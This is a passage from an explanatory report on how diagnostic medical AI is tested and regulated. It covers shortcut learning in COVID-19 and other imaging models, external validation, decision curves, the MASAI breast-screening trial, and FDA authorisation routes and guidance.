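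White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found signs that researchers do something like this. They collected 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Too many values fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Many textbooks and papers attach labels such as "good" or "excellent" to these round numbers, but nothing about patients' diseases would make values cluster there. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so journals' preference for impressive findings probably isn't the whole explanation. The study can't identify which individual values researchers had improved.

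If the frozen model fails, the developer can go back and change it, but will then need new test patients.

### How the COVID-19 models went wrong

In early 2020, developers urgently wanted X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Many took them from one public collection, which volunteers had gathered from journal articles and websites, and took their other images from older hospital collections. As a result, any difference between the sources also separated the sick from the healthy.

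In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the collection the image came from. For every pair of the four collections, the AUROC was at least 0.92. A supposed COVID-19 detector trained on the same images could therefore do very well without using the lungs. One collection contained only X-rays of children, so a network could also score well by telling children from adults.

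The two researchers then trained networks to detect COVID-19 and took the non-COVID test images from a collection they had left out of training. The networks' AUROC ranged from only 0.36 to 0.68.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical COVID-19 detection model to find out what it had learned. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays from 262 patients in the public COVID-19 collection, and their negative cases came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single American hospital. The model performed well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

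A drop like this can have causes other than a flaw in the model. For instance, the journal images might have shown more obvious disease, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. To check this, the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The gap remained, and simpler networks had the same gap.

They also built a data set that looked much safer, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. Models trained on it failed in the same way on outside data. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were collected at different times. These differences were apparently enough to cause the failure.

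*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models. All had AUROCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, a popular open collection, but did much worse on outside images and on data from a hospital. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx. Three collections curated by medical professionals didn't have these two shortcuts, though they could have had others.

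White and colleagues cite a review that judged only 7 of 606 published COVID-19 prediction models potentially useful in practice. Shortcuts were only part of the reason, since many of these models didn't use images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcuts a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models.

### The same mistake in 2026

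Newer networks haven't solved the problem. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) deliberately repeated the mistake by training two networks on images with tumours from one collection and images without tumours from another. When tested on a third collection, the networks were 50% and 53% accurate because both labelled almost every image as a tumour.

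The researchers then put images from both collections into both groups and retrained the same networks. Accuracy on the third collection rose to 85% and 89%. The new training set also contained extra images, which may explain part of the gain. The test compared slices with and without a tumour from women who all had cancer, so it doesn't show how well the networks would distinguish women with cancer from women without it.

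The brain-tumour scans have the same fault, apparently by accident. The tumour-free images came from a different source from the tumour images, so Vangala and colleagues trained a program on file details alone, such as file size, image dimensions and compression settings. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.967 using the images themselves, and the best network scored 0.989. A high score on these scans is therefore poor evidence that a network can recognise a tumour, although the result doesn't prove that the networks used a shortcut, because they had no access to the file details.

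Before training anything, a developer can check in minutes whether details in the file headers predict the diagnosis. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, propose stopping to investigate if the AUROC is above 0.60. They tried this on six public mammography collections.

In a Kaggle copy of one Saudi collection, image dimensions alone separated suspicious from normal breasts with an average AUROC of 0.979. Making every image the same size removed that clue, but simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave 0.847. Part of a Chinese collection passed both checks, but the patients' serial numbers predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99. An image network doesn't receive serial numbers, but someone had evidently filed most malignant and benign cases in separate runs of numbers, and the images in each run could differ in other ways too. Three of the six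 collections passed, but the team ran only one or two checks on each of them.

### Masking, editing and swapping sources

Once there is a trained model, the developer can look for shortcuts in three main ways.

Masking hides the part of the image where the disease would appear. For the pneumonia model, the developer blacks out the lungs in both the training and the test images, trains a second model, and compares the scores. If the full images give an AUROC of 0.90 and the masked ones 0.85, a model can achieve most of that performance without the lungs. A masked score slightly above 0.5 is less worrying, because an older patient's ribs or an enlarged heart can carry real information about risk. The edge of the mask can also reveal the shape of the lungs, so a rectangular mask is safer than one that follows their outline.

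Editing changes one detail of an image and leaves the rest alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. In the negative image, the new marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much less effect. This comparison is essential because any edit may slightly change a network's output. Peng and colleagues also used editing in their experiments with added scars and removed markers.

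AI image editors allow more ambitious tests. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) added one finding at a time, such as fluid around the lung, to real chest X-rays without disease. Several current models then gave higher probabilities for unrelated findings as well. In one large model, adding almost any abnormality raised the prediction for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Such a model may be learning that a patient looks ill in general. But the editor was imperfect. For most other findings the team requested, radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images, so some of the extra predictions were probably right.

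To swap sources, the developer collects images of ill and healthy patients from every source, then builds a test set in which the link between an image's source and what it shows is absent or reversed. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* with photoacoustic scanners, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting sound. Even after the team corrected the visible differences between two scanners of the same make and model, a network could always identify which one had taken an image.

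The team then trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries. When most patients with the disease in the training data had been scanned on one scanner, the network performed well on test patients with the same pattern and got steadily worse as the pattern weakened and reversed. When all of them had been scanned on one scanner, the network's answer depended entirely on which scanner was used. A network trained on an even mix did about equally well on both scanners.

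A related check is to train the same network on the same images to identify which collection each image came from. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) did this with mammograms, replacing the labels "normal" and "abnormal" with the name of the collection. If a network can learn this, as Rafferty and Rajan's did for chest X-rays, the developer must make sure each source supplies a similar share of ill patients.

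All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right cue. A model that passes them may still rely on a cue nobody thought of.

### External validation

The developer next validates the frozen model on external data. Consecutive patients who fit the model's intended use are best, because a hand-picked group may leave out difficult cases. The developer reports the results for each hospital separately and doesn't adjust the threshold after seeing them.

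An outside test can expose a serious failure. Lunde describes one such test of the software company Epic's sepsis warning system, which more than half of American hospitals had installed. The system missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising an alert for 18% of all hospital patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, so a hospital that relied on the system to rule it out could have lost valuable time.

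Other tools have performed well in testing. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) describe a calculator that estimates a child's risk of appendicitis. In a study of 2,089 children at eleven emergency departments, it reached an AUROC of 0.89 and did better than an established score. They also mention a machine-learning model with an AUROC of almost 0.996 on outside data, but treat results that close to perfect more as a warning than a success. Appendicitis is hard to diagnose, and surgeons remove a healthy appendix in about one in eight appendectomies.

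External validation can miss shortcuts that work in every hospital, which matters especially when the training data is doubtful. Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia are too ill to stand and have their X-ray taken in bed, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that only recognises X-rays taken in bed will have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If another hospital works the same way, the model will get the same figures there, and its developer will report that the result has been replicated. In an outpatient clinic where everyone stands, the model will miss every case of pneumonia.

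DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that this can happen. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside images, and both of the team's data sets contained a difference in how patients were positioned. Even the performance that remained on the data from Spain may therefore have depended partly on shortcuts. The remedy is to test the model among patients who share the feature it might be using as a shortcut. If the pneumonia model has an AUROC of 0.9 overall but 0.5 among patients who were all in bed, it has learned very little about pneumonia.

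### Calibration and decision curves

Testing on external patients also shows whether the model's predicted risks are right. They are often wrong when a model moves to a hospital where the disease is rarer or more common. The developer can correct the risks with local data, but then has to confirm the correction on other patients. Good calibration isn't enough, because a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated on average if 10% have the disease, but is useless for deciding whom to treat.

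A decision curve reflects both discrimination and calibration. It plots the model's net benefit across the range of risks at which doctors might act. Net benefit rises with each ill patient the model flags and falls with each false alarm. The plot compares the model with treating everyone and with treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero.

| Doctor acts at a risk of | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
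|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 400 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 85 | 200 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 20% | 70 | 80 | 0.050 | −0.125 |

The model is worth using at all three thresholds. Suppose that at another hospital, with the same mix of patients, its risk estimates are twice the true risk. A doctor who acts at a displayed risk of 10% is then acting at a true risk of 5%, and so treats 95 ill and 400 healthy patients. The net benefit falls from 0.063 to 0.051, although the AUROC doesn't change.

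Decision curves are a better guide than AUROC to whether a model could help, but faults in the test data affect them too. If the labels are wrong, or if the model relies on a shortcut that works in the test hospital, the curve will show a benefit that patients elsewhere won't get. The calculation also assumes that doctors act according to the threshold. Bašković and Pogorelić found that studies of appendicitis models often leave out calibration and clinical usefulness.

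### Can good results excuse unknown training data?

There is a respectable case that a large test on new patients from many hospitals is better evidence of a model's reliability than any amount of documentation about its training data. On this view, a patient needs the right diagnosis, and how the model learned to make it is secondary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. Good documentation also doesn't guarantee a good model, as the wrong labels in ChestX-ray14 show. And a strict rule requiring traceable training data would exclude nearly every current product, since most start from networks trained on web images that nobody can fully trace.

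Test results alone may not be enough to validate a model whose training data is undocumented. If developers don't know what was in the training data, they can't easily be sure that it excluded the test patients. Testing on newly collected, unpublished images solves that problem, but it doesn't show which kinds of patients were missing from the training data. For example, if 2% of 10,000 test patients are ill and 1% of those cases are an unusual form of the disease, the test will include about two patients with that form, too few to assess the model's accuracy on it. With a documented training set, the developer could at least check whether it included any such cases. Testing can also fail to detect shortcuts that work in every test hospital, and good results don't make up for using patients' data without their consent.

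Whether good test results can make up for untraceable data depends on where the developer used the data. If a general-purpose network learned from unknown photographs and the developer then trained it on well-documented X-rays, strong results on new patients are a reasonable answer to most of the doubt about accuracy. If the diagnostic examples are of unknown origin, as with the Kaggle stroke table, good results are still evidence of accuracy for the kinds of patients tested. But a developer with enough documented patients to show this could usually train on some of them and discard the doubtful records. Good results on untraceable test data don't show how well the model diagnoses real patients, because the patients in the data may not exist.

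### Reader studies and silent trials

The tests described so far evaluate the software alone. A reader study compares how doctors read cases with and without it. They usually do the two sets of readings several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Half start with the software and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

Reader studies are fairly quick, and they can reveal when doctors ignore correct advice or accept wrong advice. But the readers know that no patient depends on their answer, and disease is usually far more common among the study cases than among the patients doctors see on a normal working day. The reader study of qXR-Detect is therefore evidence that the software can help doctors read X-rays, but it is not evidence that the software helps them in a busy emergency department.

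In a silent trial, the software runs in the hospital but staff don't see its results. It processes each new image as it would in normal use, and researchers later compare its output with the final diagnosis. Suppose a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year runs the pneumonia model silently for four weeks, covering about 7,700 X-rays. If 2% of the patients have pneumonia and specificity is 90%, the model will raise about 750 false alarms, or 27 a day. The hospital can learn this before the alarms reach staff. A silent trial also reveals images that never arrive, arrive late or come in the wrong format, but it can't show how doctors will react to the model's results.

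### A randomised trial in breast screening

To find out whether using the software changes patients' outcomes, researchers need a comparison group. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign patients to care with or without the software, so the groups should differ in little else.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, is one of the strongest trials of diagnostic AI so far. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

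The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if the rate was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading.

The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore met the researchers' standard, but the trial didn't prove that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found that AI support had reduced the number of readings by 44%.

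The trial tested one product in one country's screening programme, and it didn't measure deaths. Other software can't borrow its results.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

Prospective trials of authorised devices are rare. In a paper published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, Lunde and five colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to results on patient outcomes. The figure of 34 is slightly too high, because the paper's table lists four of those trials as retrospective.

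Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main result. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Only nine enrolled more than 500 people, and nine reported results for any subgroup. Twelve of the 34 devices had results posted in the trial registry, and twelve had a published article. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only three had a trial.

The method probably missed some evidence. The team found registered trials through links on FDA's summary pages, so it may not have counted trials that the summaries don't mention. It didn't search systematically for unregistered studies, and manufacturers keep some of their tests private. One of the researchers, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that buyers should treat authorisation as the start of their checks. He suggests asking the seller what the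 trial's registration number and main measure are, whether its patients resemble the buyer's own, and whom it excluded.

Manufacturers can reply that many of these devices don't need such a trial. Software that measures the volume of the heart, with a doctor checking the outline, works if the measurement is right. Its effect on deaths may also be too small to detect. If a tool reduced deaths from 2.0% to 1.9%, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lunde and colleagues propose outcome trials after authorisation with a minimum of 2,000 patients, which would be far too few to detect a difference that small.

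The reply is sound for some devices, but nobody knows how many, because the researchers didn't sort the 1,357 devices by risk, by how independently they act or by how closely doctors supervise them. It is also easy to apply to devices it doesn't fit. Software that only reorders a radiologist's queue can still cause harm if it puts a patient with a collapsed lung at the bottom. A sensible test is to ask what an unnoticed error would do to the patient. If it would delay a diagnosis or lead to an unnecessary operation, accuracy on old images isn't enough.

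### Reporting standards

Readers can judge a study only if its report includes the necessary details. Several checklists now cover diagnostic AI, and the right one depends on the type of study.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test |
| CLAIM | AI studies in medical imaging |
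| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies of large language models in health care |
| SPIRIT-AI | The plan for a clinical trial of AI |
| CONSORT-AI | The results of a randomised trial of AI |

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI for a different purpose, to judge how likely a study of a prediction model is to be biased. A developer can complete a reporting checklist and still have tested the model on the wrong patients, but readers should then be able to see the mistake in the report. Vangala and colleagues suggest adding an item to such checklists that takes little effort, the score a program gets using only the file details.

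## What the United States regulator asks for

Even a well-tested model needs the FDA's permission before a developer can sell it for diagnosis in the United States. Each of the three main routes to permission requires different evidence. Much of what the agency publishes about AI is only advice, so the developer also has to know which requirements are legally binding.

### Three routes to market

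| Route | When a manufacturer uses it | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to it |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate and nothing similar exists | The probable benefits outweigh the probable risks |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

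To use the route in section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer picks an existing device with the same intended use, called the predicate, and shows that the new device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA explains in its January 2025 draft guidance that the predicate doesn't have to use AI. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is typically a reader study.

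Comparing each new product only with an earlier one, its predicate, can let performance decline over time. If FDA accepted a series of products that were each two percentage points less sensitive than their predicate, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for a fixed minimum sensitivity, which equivalence alone doesn't guarantee.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also creates a category for that type of device. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, citing the first device as their predicate. Premarket approval involves no predicate, so each manufacturer must prove its own device safe and effective.

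The pneumonia model could probably take the 510(k) route if it only helped doctors read X-rays and a suitable predicate existed. If it were meant to rule out pneumonia without a doctor, it might have no predicate, and the FDA would probably want much stronger evidence.

### What binds a manufacturer

| Document | Does it bind manufacturers? |
|---|---|
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes |
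| FDA regulations, for example on labelling and quality systems | Yes |
| Special controls for a type of device | Yes, for every device of that type |
| Final guidance | No |
| Draft guidance | No, and FDA may still change it |
| Discussion paper | No, and it doesn't state FDA's policy |

Special controls are requirements that FDA sets for a specific type of moderate-risk device, in addition to the general rules for all devices. In an order on software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, FDA (2023) wrote that the special controls would become part of the regulation for that type of device.

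In its guidance, FDA uses "should" for what it recommends but doesn't require. A manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law. Guidance still matters because it shows which questions reviewers are likely to ask, and a manufacturer that can't answer them may face a long delay.

### Binding test requirements for capsule endoscopy

On 30 November 2026, FDA published a final order on software that helps doctors search capsule endoscopy videos for signs of bleeding or disease, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a capsule containing a camera, which produces a long video of the digestive tract. The order puts the software in class II, for moderate risk, and writes the special controls for it into the regulations.

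The classification dates from 12 December 2023, when FDA authorised NaviCam ProScan, the first product of this type. The agency listed the special controls in its summary of that decision, *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*. Manufacturers have to follow the published regulation, whose wording may differ in detail from the summary.

According to the summary, manufacturers must test the software on patients who represent the intended population. They must justify the reference standard clinically and describe how they established it for both the training and the test data. The test patients must come from different sites than the training patients. Manufacturers must also test the software without a doctor's input. They must report results for each site, relevant demographic group and imaging system. The labelling must include the results and a summary of who the training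 and test patients were.

These controls don't forbid scraped or synthetic training data, but their requirement to describe the training data could exclude scraped images. A developer who had scraped capsule images from journal articles would struggle to describe how doctors reached each diagnosis, or to summarise the patients' ages and sexes.

ProScan's maker, Ankon Technologies, collected videos from 2,642 patients at eight institutions in China. It trained the lesion detector on 1,476 of them and tested it on 218 others. The software flagged 127 of the 129 test patients with lesions, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 56 of the 89 without lesions, so its specificity was only 37%.

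For individual images, specificity was 97.54%. The two figures are compatible because one false alarm makes the patient's result positive. If errors are independent, software that clears 97.54% of normal images has only about a 37% chance (0.9754^40) of clearing all 40 images from a healthy patient. A buyer who saw only the figure for images would expect far fewer false alarms.

The 218 test patients came from the same collection as the training patients, so their results couldn't show how the software would perform elsewhere. To assess that, the company used a study of 133 patients at seven European centres. Experts found significant disease in 105 of them. Doctors identified 83 of the 105 without the software and 98 with it. The average reading time fell from almost 34 minutes to less than four with the software.

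FDA granted the request but recorded several doubts. The European study hadn't measured the software's accuracy when used without a doctor, and all its readers were very experienced, so they may have relied on the software less than a beginner would. All the patients whose data trained the lesion detection were Asian, and the European study hadn't recorded race or ethnicity. FDA couldn't rule out that differences between populations affected the results.

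The reference standard also wasn't fully independent of the readings it was used to judge. The expert panel that decided which patients had disease consisted of five of the study's 22 readers, and when a reading disagreed with the panel's, the panel looked again and could change its verdict.

None of the studies in the summary took place in the United States. The FDA accepted these gaps on the condition that the company collect more evidence after release, including results for the software alone. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy binding controls and still leave important questions unanswered.

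A second program, Deep Capsule, had an easier route. In March 2026, about a year after its Portuguese maker applied, FDA found it substantially equivalent to an existing device. FDA's database lists Deep Capsule in the category that the ProScan decision created.

FDA authorised Deep Capsule eight months before the order of 30 November. In June 2026, it published a similar order for software that measures features of medical images, although the classification had applied since February 2023 (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026). Such delays are common enough that a developer who looks for special controls only in the published regulations may miss recent ones, so it is safer to search FDA's De Novo decisions as well.

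### The January 2025 draft guidance

Special controls apply to one type of device, but the January 2025 draft covers AI-enabled devices in general. It was still a draft in October 2026, and the priority list that Taylor reported doesn't oblige FDA to finish it on time.

In the draft, the FDA asks how the manufacturer collected, processed, labelled, stored and used both the training and the test data. It reasons that reviewers need this information because an AI model is part of a device's "mechanism of action".

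FDA asks for the names of the clinical sites where the data were collected, the collection dates, and the size and limitations of each data set. If the developer took data from an existing database, the application should explain why that database is appropriate. FDA also recommends assessing whether data from routine care are relevant and reliable enough for the purpose.

Under the FDA's approach, a developer may improve training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but test data should receive only the processing it would receive in real use. Suppose a pneumonia model is right on 90% of 1,800 clear X-rays and 60% of 200 blurred ones. Its accuracy is 87%, but removing the blurred X-rays would raise the figure to 90%. The developer can justify removing them only if the finished device also rejects blurred images, in which case the hospital needs to know how many patients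 will get no result.

FDA asks how the developer established the reference standard and handled unclear or missing cases, and how uncertain the standard is. If clinicians set the standard, the application should give their number and qualifications, the information they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. FDA recommends that people who label data work without seeing each other's decisions. It also asks for a detailed plan for dealing with wrong labels.

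The developer should describe the patients, the types and severity of disease, and the equipment to show that the data are representative. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US test data than other devices, because a model can be sensitive to local patterns. ProScan's evidence, which FDA accepted about a year before it issued the draft, would have looked weak by this measure.

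FDA asks how the developer divided the data and kept the test set away from the people building the model. It also recommends taking test data from different sites. This recommendation isn't binding, so the pneumonia model's developer could argue for an exception, but a developer of capsule software couldn't, because a special control requires test data from different sites.

FDA also asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment. Each group needs enough patients for a statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, FDA asks for "reasonable numbers". This is realistic, since few developers could recruit 69,500 patients to measure sensitivity precisely in a small group. But a device can therefore reach the market with subgroup results too uncertain to reveal a serious problem.

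The draft also covers models that another company has already trained. The developer should name the data set used for that earlier training and explain how it obtained the model. Naming the data set is easy for a network trained on ImageNet, but the developer can't do it if a foundation model's maker has published only a vague description of its data.

### Disclosing scraped and synthetic data

Suppose the pneumonia model's 7,000 training X-rays include 5,000 from three hospitals, 1,300 scraped from articles and websites, and 700 from an image generator. To answer FDA's questions about the scraped and generated images, the developer would disclose the following.

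| Subject | For the 1,300 scraped X-rays | For the 700 synthetic X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | Where and when the developer downloaded them, and the original hospital and dates if known | The generator, its version, the prompts, the dates and the data behind the generator if known |
| Suitability | Why images chosen for publication suit a model for everyday patients | How the developer made them, and why they suit the purpose |
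| Cleaning | How the developer found duplicates, and which images it removed or cropped | How many images the developer rejected, and why |
| Labels | Whether each diagnosis comes from a caption or a new expert reading | Whether each diagnosis comes from the prompt or a clinician's check |
| Patients | Known ages, sexes and equipment, and the share unknown | The characteristics requested, counted separately from those of real patients |
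| Separation from test data | How the developer searched for copies of test images | Whether the generator could have learned from test patients |
| Limitations | Possible shortage of mild disease and ordinary cases | Rare forms of pneumonia that the generator may not depict correctly |

In the draft, FDA accepts that a developer may not know some patient characteristics, but asks why they are missing and why the data are still suitable. An honest application would therefore disclose that the developer knows little about the patients behind nearly a fifth of the training images. Omitting this would be dishonest and legally risky, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime.

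Before writing the justification, the developer should train the model again without the scraped images. If the AUROC on the tuning patients falls only from 0.900 to 0.897, the images probably improve the model too little to justify using them. If it falls to 0.850, the developer has a reason to keep them but still has to explain what the model learned from them, since the improvement could come from a shortcut. A developer with unusual training data has good reason to seek FDA's advice before applying, through its Q-Submission programme.

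FDA's draft asks manufacturers to describe their data, but a description can be complete and still be wrong. A developer who believed one of the false accounts of the Kaggle stroke table could have named a source and a country in good faith. A reviewer who saw only that description might not have discovered the mistake, so the developer still has to check the original source.

### The public summary and the model card

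Doctors and hospitals see the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, and the public summary of FDA's decision, but not the full application. In the draft, FDA recommends that the labelling state the source of the development data, the study sites, the number of patients, their demographics and how experts determined the diagnoses. The labelling should also give similar details of the test data, report performance with confidence intervals, and explain known limitations.

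FDA suggests presenting such information in a model card, a short standard description. The draft includes a basic example and a sample 510(k) summary with a completed card. A card for the pneumonia model might read, in part: "Training data: 5,000 X-rays from three US hospitals, 1,300 from public websites with incomplete patient information, 700 computer-generated." A hospital could then ask how the developer had checked the 1,300 public X-rays.

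Model cards are voluntary, and manufacturers may have commercial reasons not to mention doubtful data, especially if competitors say nothing about theirs. The companies most likely to provide a card are therefore those with the fewest problems to disclose. A binding requirement would remove the disadvantage that honest companies face when they disclose doubtful data and their competitors don't.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

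These rules and recommendations suit software with a fixed task, such as marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. But generative AI can answer many kinds of questions, and nobody can test every possible answer. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public in that paper.

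The paper's framework for judging risk has two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which Innolitics describes as a scale from giving information, through telling the user what to do, to acting with or without supervision. The second is the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong answer. Software that explains a medical term in a report would score low on both. Software that tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home would score high for potential harm, even though the patient makes the final decision.

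In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, points out that this framework doesn't specify which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three existing device classes. Innolitics adds that the FDA doesn't address whether the ideas fit within its current legal powers.

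FDA proposes a pre-release "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would begin with benchmarks outside the clinic, such as sets of medical cases, and then confirm the results in clinical use. The comparison with doctors is limited because a doctor who passes an examination has also spent years with patients, and examiners know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect. A language model might pass the same examination because it had trained on the questions, and then fail on a case that a student would find easy. Clinical confirmation would therefore have to do more than repeat the benchmark on real patients.

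### Who would carry the risk

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards. Manufacturers can reasonably argue for this because no test before release can cover every question a user might ask, and a long trial may examine a version that is obsolete by the time it ends. Earlier release would also save them money.

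Patients would bear more of the risk. If a manufacturer tests a device on 50 ill patients and it identifies 45, the measured sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points. If the true figure is 82% and 5,000 ill patients use the device in its first year, it will miss 900 of them instead of the expected 500. Monitoring can reveal the extra missed cases only after doctors have established who was ill.

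Earlier access to the device could help clinicians in a department with too few specialists, but someone there would have to check its answers and report its mistakes. Unless the manufacturer paid for that work, the hospital would be paying for part of the evidence for a product it had bought. Under a fair arrangement, patients and clinicians would at least know which questions about the device were still open.

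Public comments closed on 19 October 2026. Even if FDA moves ahead, guidance may take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came later still. Meanwhile, FDA made policy through individual decisions. For example, it authorised the first plans for future software changes in 2020, before Congress had expressly provided for them.

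### Master files for foundation models

The discussion paper includes a possible way to deal with undocumented foundation models. A model's developer could voluntarily give FDA a master file about the model, and a device manufacturer could then refer to that file in its own application with the developer's permission. FDA already uses master files for other confidential information, such as details of materials and components.

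A master file would let a model's developer explain its training data to FDA without revealing the data to competitors. It would also save reviewers from asking every device manufacturer about the same model. But it wouldn't authorise the model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A company can only put what it knows in the file. If it scraped billions of images without recording their sources, it can't supply those sources, even confidentially. Participation would also be voluntary, and a company with many customers outside medicine may see little reason to take part.

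Device manufacturers that couldn't read the file would also have trouble checking whether their test data overlapped with the training data. The pneumonia model's developer, for example, needs to know whether the foundation model was trained on any of the test X-rays. Someone would have to compare the test images with the list of training data, but the developer would have only the images, and FDA might have only the list.

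Updates are another problem, because if the company replaces the foundation model in March, a file written about January's version no longer describes the device. FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help device manufacturers detect such changes. The simplest protection is a contract that lets the manufacturer keep using the exact version it tested.

### Software that FDA doesn't review

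The FDA does not review some software that affects diagnosis. Congress excluded decision-support software, but only if a health professional can check its recommendations and it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines, and not with images or certain signals.

For example, a program might suggest pneumonia because a patient has a fever, a high white blood cell count and a radiologist's report of consolidation. If it lists those reasons and the guideline behind them, a doctor can check the suggestion, and the program may fall outside FDA's control. A neural network that combines 40 measurements into an unexplained risk score is harder to fit into the exclusion. The distinction is sensible when doctors have time to check, but in a crowded emergency department they may accept the suggestion without checking. If the program is outside FDA's control, no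 regulator will have asked where its training data came from.

Calculators that researchers put online are another gap. The two public stroke calculators built on the untraceable Kaggle table show how easily a model can move from an article to a website. Being free doesn't by itself exempt a calculator from the law, because its intended use decides whether it is a device. The exclusion for health professionals also doesn't cover a diagnostic tool meant for patients. But a researcher can publish a calculator without telling FDA, and the agency can act only once it learns about it.

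FDA can also choose not to enforce some requirements. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot programme in which selected makers of digital devices for certain chronic conditions may offer them to patients before authorisation while collecting data on how the devices perform. The pneumonia model wouldn't qualify, because pneumonia isn't one of those conditions. Such a pilot can produce evidence from ordinary care, but participating patients use a device that hasn't passed the usual review.

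In December 2025, FDA (2025) invited comments on several types of radiology AI, including programs that detect disease or move urgent images up the queue. The notice appears to concern exempting them from 510(k) review, a wider change that could directly affect X-ray software. Manufacturers might still have to meet special controls, but no reviewer would check the evidence before a product went on sale. A manufacturer with doubtful training data would then decide for itself whether its explanation of the data was adequate.

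### Models that hospitals build themselves

FDA review is designed mainly for companies that sell devices. The legal position is less clear for a hospital that builds a model for its own patients and may never sell it. Such a model, like the one that drafts X-ray reports at the Illinois hospital group, can affect as many patients as a commercial product.

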